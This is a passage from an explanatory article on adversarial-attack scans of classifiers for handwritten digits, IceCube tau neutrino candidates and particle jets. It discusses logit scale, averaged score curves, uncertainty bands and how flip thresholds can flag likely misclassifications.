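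Changing β moves the curve along the axis without altering its shape. Setting β to 4 has the same effect on the attack as doubling s, so it halves the flip threshold in s but does not change the size of any jump.

The gap in the curve is a known consequence of minimising a sum. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) discusses it for engineering designs, where making a structure lighter may make it less stiff. The best available combinations of two such quantities form a curve. Minimising a weighted sum of them is like pushing a straight line towards that curve until it touches. If part of the curve bulges away from the line, the line touches on either side of the bulge but never inside it, whatever weights the sum uses. Setting a limit on one quantity and minimising the other can reach every point.

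For an attack, the two quantities are the squared size of the change and the square of the remaining score. With m = 8, some altered images have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, but none of them is the MiniFool solution at any s. A finer grid of strengths would locate the jump more precisely, but the scan would still skip these scores. An attack with a fixed limit on the mean squared change would find these images and give a smooth curve for the same input. So an analyst can't conclude from a sudden fall in a MiniFool scan that the network's output changes suddenly at the decision boundary.

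### The effect of logit scale

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number changes the scores but not their order, so the model still assigns each input to the same class. Engineers often do this to improve calibration, and they call the divisor the temperature.

Under a fixed-budget attack, the division reduces m and W by the same factor. Their ratio stays the same, so the flip threshold and every decision are unchanged, but the score falls more gradually. For example, an input with m = 8 and W = 200 flips at ε = 0.04, and its score at ε = 0.02 is 0.98. If all logits are eight times smaller, its score starts at 0.73 and falls to 0.62 at ε = 0.02.

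The penalised attack is different, because its cost contains the score itself. The division reduces m and G by the same factor, but the threshold in s does not depend only on their ratio. For the same input, suppose that G × √N is 10 before the division. The three margins in the earlier table then describe one input at three logit scales:

| Logits divided by | Original score | Flip threshold in ε | Flip threshold in s |
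|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9997 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 2.26 |

In all three rows, the nearest boundary is a root-mean-square change of 0.8 nominal uncertainties away. The threshold in s is always higher than this, and much higher in the last row, where the original score is lowest. Judged by that threshold, this version looks about two and a half times as robust as the one with the highest score. Thresholds in s from two networks are therefore hard to compare unless their logits have similar scales, and recalibrating a single network changes all of its thresholds.

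In practice, even a fixed-budget threshold can change with logit scale, because the scale may affect how well the attack searches for a perturbation. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD on a CIFAR-10 model after dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. At the original scale, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. Rescaling the logits alone made it effective.

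In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) produced the reverse effect on purpose by using a temperature well below 1 to make a classifier of film reviews extremely confident. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 88.96%, but its accuracy under a standard word-replacement attack rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. They call this an illusion of robustness because the rescaling made successful changes harder for the attack to find without removing any of them.

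### Equal scores, different logits

*How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem, 2018) gave an early demonstration that very different logits can produce the same softmax score. It used a photograph that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, identified as an arctic fox with a score of 0.99. The network classified three altered versions of the photograph as "radio", each with a score of 1, but their logits for "radio" were about 100, 500 and 4,000. No genuine image in the ImageNet validation set produced a logit above about 52 for any class, and the highest for "radio" was about 23.

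The three scores were equal because computers store numbers with limited precision. With two classes and 32-bit arithmetic, the score rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17, so a curve can stay flat while an attack cuts the margin from 200 to 20. In a follow-up paper, *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) tracked 1,000 adversarial images over 100 steps of two attacks. The average score of the top class reached 100% after a few steps, while its logit kept rising.

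Scores that are not close to 1 can also hide changes. In the 2018 experiments, the group raised the logits of two classes together. The top score stayed near 0.6, but the altered images became steadily better at fooling a second network that was not used to make them. The top logit was not a sufficient measure either, because its average fell quickly when the attack promoted several classes at once.

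These experiments show that a scan that stores only softmax scores can lose information the network has already computed. They were about the strength of adversarial images, and in the first one the attack kept pushing the image further into a wrong class. They did not test whether logits help to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

Recording the logit margin recovers much of the lost information and takes almost no extra work. With two classes, the margin adds nothing to an unrounded score, but with ten it can distinguish very different cases that have the same score. For example, if "9" has a score of 0.40, the margin is only 0.13 when "4" has 0.35, but 1.8 when the other nine digits share the rest equally.

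Logit margins still cannot be compared between networks with different logit scales. Croce and Hein propose removing the effect of scale by dividing the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 5, 2 and 1, the resulting ratio is 3/4, and it stays 3/4 if all the logits are halved. The ratio requires at least three classes.

A plot of the margin also shows departures from linearity. Under a fixed-budget attack on the linear model, the margin falls along a straight line with slope −W. If a real network's margin falls from 8 to 6 as ε goes from 0 to 0.01, a straight line through those points reaches zero, where the prediction flips, at ε = 0.04. If the prediction flips at 0.02 instead, the margin must have fallen faster beyond ε = 0.01. For MiniFool, the same check requires plotting the margin against the recorded size of the change.

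## What did scans of digits, neutrino events and particle jets find?

Flek and colleagues ran MiniFool scans on handwritten digits, neutrino events from IceCube and particle jets from the Large Hadron Collider. In all three, the scores of wrong predictions tended to drop at lower attack strengths than those of correct ones. The experiments differ in their nominal uncertainties, the predictions they compared and how clearly the right and wrong predictions separated.

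### Handwritten digits

Flek and colleagues first illustrated the attack on MNIST, a familiar problem. They trained a standard feedforward network, in which data pass through the layers in one direction only. It classified over 98% of the test images correctly.

Both 9s described earlier flipped at s = 0.2. The one the network had read correctly became a "4", and the one it had misread as an "8" became a "9". In each altered image, the original and new classes together have about 99% of the total score. The cost function allowed the lost score to spread over all nine other digits, but each attack moved the image towards one of them.

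The scan covered about 200 misclassified test images and another 200 that the network had classified correctly. The plot shows each group's average score curve with a band of one standard deviation. The average for the correct group declined gradually as s increased, while the average for the misclassified group dropped much faster. The paper concludes that incorrect predictions are typically less robust. It doesn't mention matching the two groups by original confidence, so part of the gap may come from lower starting scores in the misclassified group.

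The standard MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so a network with over 98% accuracy misclassifies fewer than 200 of them. The misclassified group must therefore include nearly all of the network's errors, while the correct group includes only about 2% of its correct predictions.

### Where do flipped errors land?

At s = 0.2, about 80% of the misclassified digits had the correct label after the attack, even though MiniFool does not use the true labels. If the attack had changed each label to one of the nine other digits at random, about 11% would have been correct, so for most of these errors the true digit was probably the easiest alternative to reach. The 80% is a share of all misclassified images, including any whose label did not change, so the share among those that changed may be higher.

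The attack is still no use for correcting a classifier's errors, because an analyst would first have to know which predictions were wrong. If it flipped every prediction in the test set, it would fix about 160 errors but make about 9,800 correct predictions wrong.

*ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) reports figures for photographs of 68% for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 33% for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. These are not directly comparable with results from scans that alter the input, because the paper's method alters the scores that the classifier returns and leaves the photograph unchanged. The method is meant to stop people from copying a classifier by training a new model on its outputs. When it acts with a small minimum strength on every input, it flips some predictions whose logit margins were already very small.

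Among flipped predictions that were originally wrong, the two percentages give the share for which the true class had the second-highest score, not the share that flipped to the true class. The defence doesn't necessarily favour the runner-up. For 63% of CIFAR-10 images and 98% of CIFAR-100 images, the class it raised most was at least five places below the top one. Ullah and Khojasteh say only that a fraction of the flips land on the true label.

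Their figures therefore can't confirm or contradict the 80% for MNIST, but they support the idea behind it, that the true class often ranks close behind the predicted one when a classifier makes an error with low confidence. Even the 33% is far above the 1% that random choice among the 99 other classes would give. The lower figure for CIFAR-100 may be due to both its larger number of classes and its weaker classifier, which was right on 71% of images, compared with 93% for CIFAR-10.

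The neutrino and jet experiments had only two classes, so a wrong prediction that flips always becomes correct. A high rate of corrected errors in these experiments would therefore not be evidence of anything.

### From a neutrino to three images

Neutrinos are very light, uncharged particles that rarely interact with matter. Their three types are electron, muon and tau neutrinos. At the energies of interest here, the Earth's atmosphere produces very few tau neutrinos, so a detected one probably came from a source in space.

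IceCube has 5,160 light sensors on 86 vertical cables, buried in about a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice. When a tau neutrino hits an atomic nucleus in the ice, it can produce a shower of particles and a tau lepton, a heavy, short-lived relative of the electron. The tau lepton travels a short way and decays, usually producing a second shower. Both showers emit light. An electron neutrino typically produces a single shower, so the network has to distinguish two flashes from one.

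This is difficult because the flashes are so close together. *Observation of Seven Astrophysical Tau Neutrino Candidates with IceCube* (Abbasi, Ackermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the tau lepton travels only 10 to 20 metres in the events its search selects. The 60 sensors on each cable are about 17 metres apart.

The group turned each event into three images, one for the cable that received the most light and one for each of two neighbouring cables. Each image has 60 rows, one per sensor, and 500 columns, each covering 3.3 billionths of a second. Each pixel's value is the amount of light a sensor recorded in that interval. The three images contain 90,000 values in total.

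Three networks based on the image classifier VGG16, all trained on simulated events, then scored each event. One separated tau neutrinos from single showers, and the other two rejected different kinds of background involving muons. An event had to score at least 0.99 on the first network, 0.98 on the second and 0.85 on the third, with a stricter limit on the third for some events at the detector's edge. In 9.7 years of data, 8,188 events passed the preliminary selection and seven passed all three networks.

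Flek and colleagues attacked only the first network, which gives likely tau neutrinos a score close to 1 and likely electron neutrinos a score close to 0. They say their nominal uncertainty, 10% of the light recorded in each pixel, roughly reflects the experimental error.

Setting each pixel's uncertainty to 10% of its signal affects how robust the network appears. Abbasi and colleagues calculated how strongly each pixel influences the first network's score in the candidate events. The score was most sensitive at the leading and trailing edges of the light, roughly where the signal drops to zero, and much less sensitive in the brightest regions. But MiniFool has the least freedom to change faint pixels and cannot change dark ones at all. If the real errors in those pixels are larger than 10% of the signal, the predictions may be less robust than they appear in the scan.

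*Summary of IceCube Tau Neutrino Searches and Flavor Composition Measurements* (2023) describes a related test on sensors that record two separate peaks of light, one from each shower. Smoothing these signals showed that the scores depended on the overall structure of the event and not on the double peaks, so an attack can't be expected to succeed just by merging two peaks at one sensor.

### One simulated event and seven real ones

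Flek and colleagues first show an attack on a simulated electron neutrino that the network had mistaken for a tau neutrino with a score of 0.9907. At s = 0.1, the attack reduced the score to 0.1413, which corrected the error.

The assumed uncertainty at this strength was only 1% of each pixel's signal, so if the penalty averages over only the pixels that the attack could alter, the root-mean-square change was less than 1% of the recorded signal. Individual pixels may have changed by more, but Flek and colleagues judged all the changes statistically plausible as measurement errors.

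Flek and colleagues then scanned the seven real candidates. At s = 1, the nominal 10% uncertainty, one candidate's score fell far below 1 and the other six stayed close to 1. That candidate flipped somewhat below s = 1. The other six flipped only near s = 10, where the assumed uncertainty is about 100% of each pixel's signal. The researchers say the experiment rules out errors that large.

Because nobody knows the true type of these seven neutrinos, Flek and colleagues attacked simulated tau and electron neutrinos that had passed the final selection, for comparison. For each group, they plotted the ranges that contained the central 68.3% and 99.7% of scores at each strength. The network's classification typically flipped at s = 1 or below for the electron neutrinos, which it had misclassified, and at a much larger s for the tau neutrinos. One of the real candidates behaved like the simulated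 electron neutrinos, and the other six behaved like the simulated tau neutrinos.

This is the clearest separation in the three experiments. The real events' flip thresholds differ by a factor of about ten, with none in between, and the simulated groups differ in the same direction. Every event had passed the same strict score limits, so both groups started with scores of at least 0.99. The main weakness is that the ranges depend on simulation. If the simulation describes faint signals or the ice inaccurately, real tau neutrinos may not flip at the same strengths as simulated ones.

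### An earlier attack on the same candidates

Abbasi and colleagues had already attacked the seven candidates with a method based on DeepFool, which looks for a small change that flips the prediction. They could force only one out of the selected sample, and only when the average change over all pixels was at least 2.5%. They considered a change that large to be well outside their estimated uncertainties and concluded that the networks were robust. They do not identify the event, so it is unclear whether it is the one that flipped early in the MiniFool scan.

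Both attacks found one candidate that was easier to overturn than the rest, but the results differ in how worrying they seem. In the MiniFool scan, the fragile candidate flipped within the nominal uncertainty. The two limits are defined differently, since one is an average change over the whole image and the other sets the penalty for changes in each pixel. The criteria for success also differ, because an event leaves the selected sample once its first score drops below 0.99, whereas a flip requires a drop below 0.5.

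Abbasi and colleagues also tested the opposite error by attacking 634 simulated electron neutrinos, allowing uncertainties of up to 10% in individual pixels. The networks misclassified only one as a tau neutrino. MiniFool flipped simulated electron neutrinos easily, but the network had already mistaken those events for tau neutrinos, and the attack moved them back towards the correct class. The two results suggest that the first network's boundary is much closer to its rare errors than to most electron neutrinos.

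### Does the expected background support the scan?

Abbasi and colleagues expected about 0.5 background events in their final sample. Flek and colleagues found one fragile candidate and describe this as consistent with that estimate.

The number of fragile candidates is consistent with the background estimate, but the agreement is weak evidence. If the number of background events follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, a mean of 0.5 gives a 61% chance of none, 30% of one and 9% of two or more. Finding no fragile candidates would have agreed with the estimate slightly better. Four or five would have conflicted with it, so the comparison does rule out a scan that flags most of the sample.

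The background also includes some events that the network would be right to call tau neutrinos. Of the 0.5 background events expected, about 0.3 are neutrinos of other types from space, and nearly all the rest are neutrinos from the atmosphere. The atmospheric neutrinos include an estimated 0.1 events from the decay of short-lived particles in the atmosphere, and about 85% of these are tau neutrinos. They count as background because they did not come from space, but a scan of the network's score would not be expected to flag them. The expected number of events with the wrong neutrino type is therefore closer to 0.4.

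The published discovery doesn't depend on the fragile event being a tau neutrino. Abbasi and colleagues calculated the significance, about five standard deviations, from the number of candidates, their scores and the expected background. This calculation allows for some of the seven candidates being misclassified.

### Particle jets

The third experiment tested whether the same pattern appears in data that aren't images. A quark produced in a collision turns into a narrow spray of particles called a jet. Physicists want to distinguish jets produced by b quarks, one of the heavier types, from jets produced by lighter quarks and gluons.

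Flek and colleagues used simulated collisions that the CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider released publicly. They trained DeepJet, a network that CMS researchers developed for this task, using 10 million jets, 2 million of them for validation. Some of its more than 600 inputs describe the whole jet, such as its momentum, and others describe individual particles within it. DeepJet gives probabilities for six types of jet, which Flek and colleagues combined into two classes, "b jet" and "other".

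Some inputs are particle counts or yes-or-no flags, and a small continuous error in these has no obvious physical meaning. Flek and colleagues describe the test as a simple stress test and warn that the values of s have no physical interpretation.

They first attacked all one million test jets and measured how well DeepJet still separated b jets from other jets. They used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen b jet gets a higher b-jet score than a randomly chosen jet of another kind. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They followed the CMS jet-tagging group's convention of calculating it as the area above the curve. The group usually plots the error rate on the vertical axis, so this area has the same meaning as an ordinary AUC.

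| Attack parameter s | AUC | Pairs of jets in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.932 | 6.8% |
| 0.0003 | 0.887 | 11.3% |
| 1 | 0.752 | 24.8% |

At s = 0.0002, performance was almost the same as without an attack. It then fell quickly as s increased, but the additional losses were smaller beyond s = 0.03. Even at s = 1, where the assumed uncertainty was as large as the typical size of the inputs, the AUC was well above chance. That may be partly because the attack was limited to ten iterations per jet.

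The AUC also understates how many predictions the attack changed. Because MiniFool attacks the originally predicted class, it pushed correctly classified jets towards the wrong class, which lowers the AUC, and misclassified jets towards the right one, which raises it. An attack on the true class would have pushed both groups towards the wrong class, and the AUC could have fallen further.

This first test measures DeepJet's overall performance under attack, not whether its wrong predictions are more fragile. To test that, Flek and colleagues scanned 200 randomly chosen jets that DeepJet had labelled as b jets with a score of at least 87%. Half of these labels were correct.

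The average score again stayed high up to larger values of s for correctly classified jets than for misclassified ones. This comparison is more informative than the one for digits because both groups had high original scores. It does not completely remove the effect of confidence, since scores of 87% and 99.9% correspond to logit margins of 1.9 and 6.9.

The classification of these 200 jets changed most at higher values of s than in the full test set. The reason may be their high original scores, since a larger logit margin raises the flip threshold when everything else is equal. The higher iteration limit in this scan (1,000 instead of ten) can't explain the shift, because a longer search should make the attack stronger and move the change to lower s. The two plots also show different quantities, an AUC for a million jets and an average score for 200, so their values of s are only roughly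 comparable.

### What the experiments have in common

All three experiments used the same cost function and tracked the score of the original class. In each, the wrong predictions were less robust as a group than the correct ones. This pattern appeared in a small digit classifier, a large image network and a network for lists of physical quantities, so it is unlikely to be specific to one type of data or network. However, the same team ran all the experiments with the same attack, MiniFool, so a bias in the attack could affect every result.

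| | Digits | Neutrinos | Jets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Nominal uncertainty | Pixel brightness | 10% of recorded light | 1 after rescaling |
| Original class | Any digit | Tau neutrino | b jet |
| Minimum original score | None stated | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Known right and wrong cases | About 200 of each | Simulated events | 100 of each |
| Summary of the curves | Mean and standard deviation | Central 68.3% and 99.7% | Mean and standard deviation |

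The digit experiment covers errors in all ten classes. The neutrino and jet scans cover only false positives, because every input was initially classified as a tau neutrino in the first and as a b jet in the second. They provide no evidence about tau neutrinos that the network rejected or b jets that it missed. This is enough for a physicist checking a list of candidates, but a general test of a classifier would also have to scan the rejected inputs.

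The experiments also support different practical conclusions. Only the neutrino experiment has both real, unlabelled events and an uncertainty based on a measuring instrument, so a flip at s = 1 can at least be compared with a realistic error. For digits, the uncertainty in brightness is assumed, not based on any scanner or camera. For jets, only the order of the curves has a clear meaning.

### Later work

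Researchers have since developed related attacks for particle physics, but they have mostly studied the reliability of whole networks. In their 2026 follow-up, Flek and colleagues put tighter physical constraints on the attacks and tested them on three simulated collider tasks. One network separated pairs of top quarks from pairs of W bosons, another separated quark jets from gluon jets, and the third classified events by whether their missing energy exceeded a threshold. The attacks changed 2–3% of the predictions.

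In the top-quark task, the network used 12 measured quantities, with assumed uncertainties of 2% for momenta and 0.1% for angles. The attack could change each value by up to three times its uncertainty. At a fixed rate of background rejection, the share of top-quark events that the network accepted fell from 60% to 58%. A second network of the same design, trained to tell the attacked top-quark events from the originals, did no better than chance.

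*Shapes are not enough* (2026) introduces an attack called CONSERVAttack, which keeps the distributions of individual quantities and the correlations between them within their uncertainties. It changed predictions at high rates in jet tagging and in separating signal from background. The rate in the other work was 2–3%, which shows how much such rates depend on the task and the exact constraints.

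Neither the follow-up by Flek and colleagues nor CONSERVAttack replicates the MiniFool comparison. The follow-up's attack works against the true class instead of the original class, and CONSERVAttack is also designed to produce errors.

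## What does an averaged curve show, and what does it hide?

Flek and colleagues reported an average score curve for each group of digits and each group of jets. An average can fall smoothly even if each individual score drops abruptly, so its slope shows little about how any one prediction behaves under attack.

### Steps that average to a slope

Suppose each input scores 1 below its flip threshold and 0 at or above it. The group's average score at strength s is then the share of inputs that have not yet flipped. If half the inputs flip at s = 0.1 and the other half at s = 10, the average is 0.5 at every strength in between, although no input ever scores 0.5.

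If the thresholds vary more, the steps disappear from the average. With 200 inputs whose thresholds are spaced at equal ratios from 0.1 to 10, each flip lowers the average by only 0.005, so the average is practically a straight line from 1 to 0 when attack strength is plotted on a logarithmic axis. 200 identical inputs whose scores fall gradually could produce the same line.

Real curves are only roughly steps. In a MiniFool scan, the score of a confident prediction tends to drop abruptly but often stays well above zero. If every input scores about 0.98 before its flip and 0.20 after it, the average is 0.20 plus 0.78 times the share of inputs not yet flipped. The average is 0.59 when half the inputs have flipped, and it levels off at 0.20 when all of them have.

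The average for the correctly classified digits declined gradually, perhaps only because a few more of them flipped at each strength. The average for the misclassified digits dropped faster because more of them had lost their scores at low strengths, but their individual scores did not necessarily fall more steeply.

Psychologists faced the same problem when they studied learning. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites the psychologist Estes's warning that infinitely many kinds of individual curve can produce the same average. If people discover a rule suddenly but at different times, their average performance improves gradually. *Slow or sudden*, which discusses learning curves in neuroscience, traces concerns about averaging over animals to the 1930s.

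The spread of the scores helps tell the two cases apart. For scores between 0 and 1 with an average of μ, the standard deviation can't exceed √(μ(1 − μ)), and it reaches that limit only if every score is 0 or 1. At an average of 0.6, the limit is 0.49. A measured standard deviation of 0.45 would mean most scores are near 0 or 1, while one of 0.10 would mean most are near 0.6.

Another remedy is to divide each input's attack strengths by its flip threshold before averaging, so that every curve flips at 1. Sudden drops then stay sudden in the average. This leaves out any input that never flipped, so the analyst should report how many there were.

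### Three kinds of band

Researchers usually draw a shaded band around an average curve, and the band's meaning depends on how they calculated it. A standard deviation band shows how widely individual scores vary. A standard error band shows how precisely the average is known, and its width is based on the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of inputs. A quantile band contains a stated central share of the scores, such as the middle 68.3%.

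The table compares them for an invented group of 200 inputs whose scores drop straight from 1 to 0.

| Not yet flipped | Average | Standard deviation | Standard error | Central 68.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.015 | 1 only |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.028 | 0 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.035 | 0 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.021 | 0 only |

The standard error is the right measure for judging whether the groups differ. Suppose that at some strength 80% of the correct predictions and 50% of the wrong ones have not flipped, with 200 inputs in each group. The averages differ by 0.30, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.045, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Bands of one standard deviation would overlap from 0.4 to 1.0, which might mislead readers into doubting the difference.

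The standard error is useless for deciding which group an input belongs to, because it shrinks as the groups grow while the individual scores stay just as mixed. In the same example, an unflipped input could easily come from either group. The standard deviation describes the spread of individual scores, but a band of one standard deviation around the average suits scores that cluster near the middle. Here the scores are at the two ends, and for the group with 95% unflipped the band would reach 1.17, although a softmax score cannot exceed 1.

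Quantile bands stay within the possible range and show where individual scores lie. For step-like curves, the lower edge of the central 68.3% band drops when about 16% of the inputs have flipped, and the upper edge drops when about 84% have. Flek and colleagues used such bands for their simulated neutrinos and drew the seven real candidates as separate lines.

Even a quantile band can hide a gap in the scores. When half the inputs score 0 and half score 1, the band covers the whole range from 0 to 1, including the empty middle, so it helps to draw some individual curves as well. Wide bands also require large groups of inputs. A central 99.7% band leaves out 0.15% of the scores at each end, so an analyst would need almost 7,000 inputs to have ten beyond each edge.

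The standard error applies to one strength at a time. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the sampling error across the whole curve. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to attacks that reword financial texts. They approximate each text's flip threshold by dividing its classification margin by the speed at which rewording can reduce that margin, much as the linear model divides m by W. The share of texts with a threshold below a given budget is then a cumulative distribution, so the inequality applies.

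If n inputs are drawn independently, there is at least a 95% chance that the measured share of flipped inputs is within 1.36/√n of the true share at all attack strengths simultaneously. This margin is about 0.10 for 200 inputs and 0.14 for 100, the number of jets in each of the two groups. It covers only sampling error, assumes that the classifier was not chosen using the same inputs, and doesn't correct for an attack that misses smaller perturbations.

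None of these bands covers variation between trained networks. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports very large differences in certified robustness between networks trained from different random seeds. An analyst who wants to generalise from one network to a training method therefore has to repeat the scan on several networks retrained with different seeds.

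### The robustness-perturbation curve

The robustness-perturbation curve is a close relative of the averaged score curve. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify input x, with d(x) = 0 if the model is already wrong. The curve is

ρ(ε) = share of inputs with d(x) > ε

The averaged curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and falls as the allowed change, ε, grows. A minimum-norm attack needs to run only once per input to produce the whole curve. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* explains that the analyst can sort the inputs by the size of the change the attack found, then count how many have a change larger than each ε.

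That checklist recommended such a plot in early 2019. Later that year, *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed treating robustness as a function of ε instead of measuring it at a single ε. Its "robustness curve" plots the share of errors, so it rises where ρ(ε) falls. Dong and colleagues then used curves of accuracy against budget to compare 16 models under 15 attacks, and found that the models' ranking could change with the budget.

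Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found that 12 of 22 recent conference papers on adversarial robustness gave results for only one value of ε. They showed on CIFAR-10 that this is risky because the ranking of two networks can depend on ε. At an L∞ limit of 1/255, an adversarially trained network had an error rate of 38%, and a network trained with a different robust method had 43%. At 4/255 the first network did worse, with 68% against 57%, and at 8/255 the gap widened to 92% against 73%. Some curves also changed slope near the ε used in training, a possible sign that training had moved the decision boundary just beyond the distance at which people would test it.

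Scionis and colleagues found similar reversals among 30 more recent models and proposed ranking models by the area under the curve. This area equals the average of d(x) over the dataset. Using it removes the need to choose one ε, but the average can be far from the distance for any individual input. For two inputs with distances of 0.1 and 10, it is 5.05.

For a group of wrong predictions, ρ(ε) is zero at every ε, so, like the "radius of robustness" mentioned earlier, it can't show whether wrong predictions are more fragile than correct ones. Göpfert and colleagues also defined a "margin curve", which gives the share of inputs whose prediction changes from the model's original class. For the digits, this curve would allow a direct comparison of the two groups. When the individual score curves are steps, their average approximates one minus that share. The approximation is looser for MiniFool,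 because scores stay above zero after the prediction changes and s is not a distance.

The norm can also change the shape of a group's curve. Göpfert and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier, a different norm only stretches or compresses the horizontal axis. They then constructed a curved boundary and a set of points that all lie at an L2 distance of 1 from it. These points all flip at the same strength in L2 but at several strengths in L∞. A steep group curve therefore shows that the inputs are equally robust in the norm used for the scan, but not necessarily in others.

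### The distribution of flip thresholds

Plotting every input's flip threshold avoids most of these problems, and the scan has already produced the data. In *Robustness distributions in neural network verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) studied such distributions for 12 MNIST networks. They used a verifier, a program that can prove that no perturbation within a limit changes the class, to search for the largest limit it could prove for each correctly classified image. For 11 of the 12 networks, the results were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the thresholds follow a bell curve. If thresholds followed this distribution and each input's score dropped in a single step, the average score would trace a smooth S-shape on a logarithmic axis, much like the curve of one gradually declining input. Most of the adversarially trained networks they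 tested did not fit this distribution, so an analyst can't assume it.

Bosman and colleagues found that the same images tended to be fragile in different networks, although the correlation was weaker for test images than for training images. They also found images that one network misclassified after a small change but another misclassified only after a much larger one. A flip threshold therefore depends on both the image and the network.

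Several papers from 2026 score individual inputs by how easily an attack succeeds on them. *OTI* (2026) proposes a measure for images that requires no model, to help choose images for training or for efficient attacks. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) tries to predict from an unaltered image how much computation an attack will need to make an object detector miss a person. Both treat differences between inputs as worth measuring, but they estimate the difficulty beforehand, whereas a scan measures it by attacking.

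In *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, Sridhar (2026) studies bird classifiers that first estimate readable features, such as beak shape. The paper defines an input's attackability as one divided by the size of the smallest change to those features that flips the prediction. Averages of this score need care because the most fragile inputs dominate them. For example, if the smallest changes for two inputs have sizes 0.01 and 1, their attackabilities are 100 and 1, and the average is 50.5.

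Sridhar proposes reporting the median, the 95th percentile and the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values), but the results table gives only one attackability and one distance for each model. In every row where rounding allows a check, the distance is the reciprocal of the attackability. Separately calculated averages would be reciprocals only if all the inputs had the same distance, so the distance column adds no information about the spread.

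A small fragile group barely affects an average. If 2% of inputs flip at a hundredth of the usual strength, the averaged curve is only about 0.02 lower there. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, looked for such cases. They gave a wrong label to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, choosing ones that seemed easy to attack according to m − εW, the linear model's estimate of the margin left after an attack of size ε. They then trained a network adversarially on this data and tested the images for which it had learned the wrong label.

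An attack with a limit of 8/255 restored the original label for 91% of these images, and an attack with half that limit restored it for 61%. At 8/255, attacks succeeded on only 37% of ordinary images that the network had classified correctly. Networks trained with two other methods had nearly the same accuracy under attack as the first, between 50% and 53%, but their restoration rates were 89% and 64%. These results show that networks with similar averages can differ greatly in their most fragile cases. They don't show how fragile ordinary errors are, because Jung and Szyller made these errors deliberately and selected them for fragility.

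A useful report of a scan should therefore include the flip thresholds for each group, or at least the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles. It should also give the number of inputs that had not flipped at the highest strength tested. Their thresholds are unknown, so an average can't properly include them, but the median can still be calculated if more than half the group has flipped.

### Placing one unlabelled input

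With two labelled reference groups, an analyst can estimate how likely the prediction for an unlabelled input is to be wrong. The calculation needs the share of each group that flips in the same range of attack strengths as the input, and the odds of a wrong prediction before the scan. The analyst then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying those odds by the ratio of the two shares.

Take the seven neutrino candidates, with an expected background of 0.5 events. If that background consists entirely of misclassified events, the odds of background to signal are 0.5 to 6.5 for each candidate, or a 7% chance of being background. Suppose that 80% of simulated background events and 5% of simulated signal events flip below s = 1. These two rates are invented for the example.

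| | Background | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected events | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Share flipping below s = 1 (invented) | 80% | 5% |
| Expected to flip below s = 1 | 0.40 | 0.325 |
| Expected not to flip below s = 1 | 0.10 | 6.175 |

An event that flips early has a 0.40 / 0.725 chance of being background, or about 55%. For an event that does not flip early, the chance is 0.10 / 6.275, or less than 2%. Background events are 16 times as likely as signal events to flip early, but signal events are so much more numerous that an event that flips early is only slightly more likely to be background than signal.

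The starting odds matter just as much in other applications. If a digit classifier had 98% accuracy and the same invented rates, only about 25% of the predictions that flip early would be wrong.

The early-flip rate for signal events also has to be precise, because a small change in it greatly changes the chance that an early-flipping neutrino is background. If five of 100 simulated signal events flip early, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, and that chance would range from 75% down to 36%. Narrower ranges of s would use more of the information in a threshold, since an event that flips at 0.9 may be much more like signal than one that flips at 0.1, but each range would contain fewer reference events.

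All of this assumes that the reference simulation matches the real data. Flek and colleagues warn that subtle errors in simulating an instrument can make a network learn features that may not be real, and that the resulting loss of performance is hard to measure. If such errors made real signal events flip early 20% of the time instead of 5%, the chance of background in the example would be 24%, and the analyst could not detect the mistake from the simulated curves. The reference events must also have passed the same selection as the real ones, and the analyst must attack both with the same settings.

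Seven real events are too few for even a partial check, but a larger sample would allow one. With the same odds and rates, about 10% of real events should flip early, or roughly 70 out of 700. If 150 did, either the background estimate or the reference rates would have to be wrong.

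## Could measurement error alone have flipped the prediction?

Flek and colleagues regard a flip at or below s = 1, the nominal uncertainty, as a sign of a less robust classification. But a neutrino candidate that flips at s = 0.8 doesn't show that measurement error alone could have produced the network's answer. Although the root-mean-square change is no larger than the error physicists already expect, the attack sets whether each value goes up or down, unlike random error.

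### Noise and attacks of the same size

The linear model shows how much the choice of direction matters. In that model, G measures how strongly the logit margin responds to changes as large as the nominal uncertainties. Suppose that the errors in N input values are independent and that each has a standard deviation of s nominal uncertainties. Some errors raise the margin and others lower it, so their effects largely cancel. The margin typically moves, in either direction, by

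s × G

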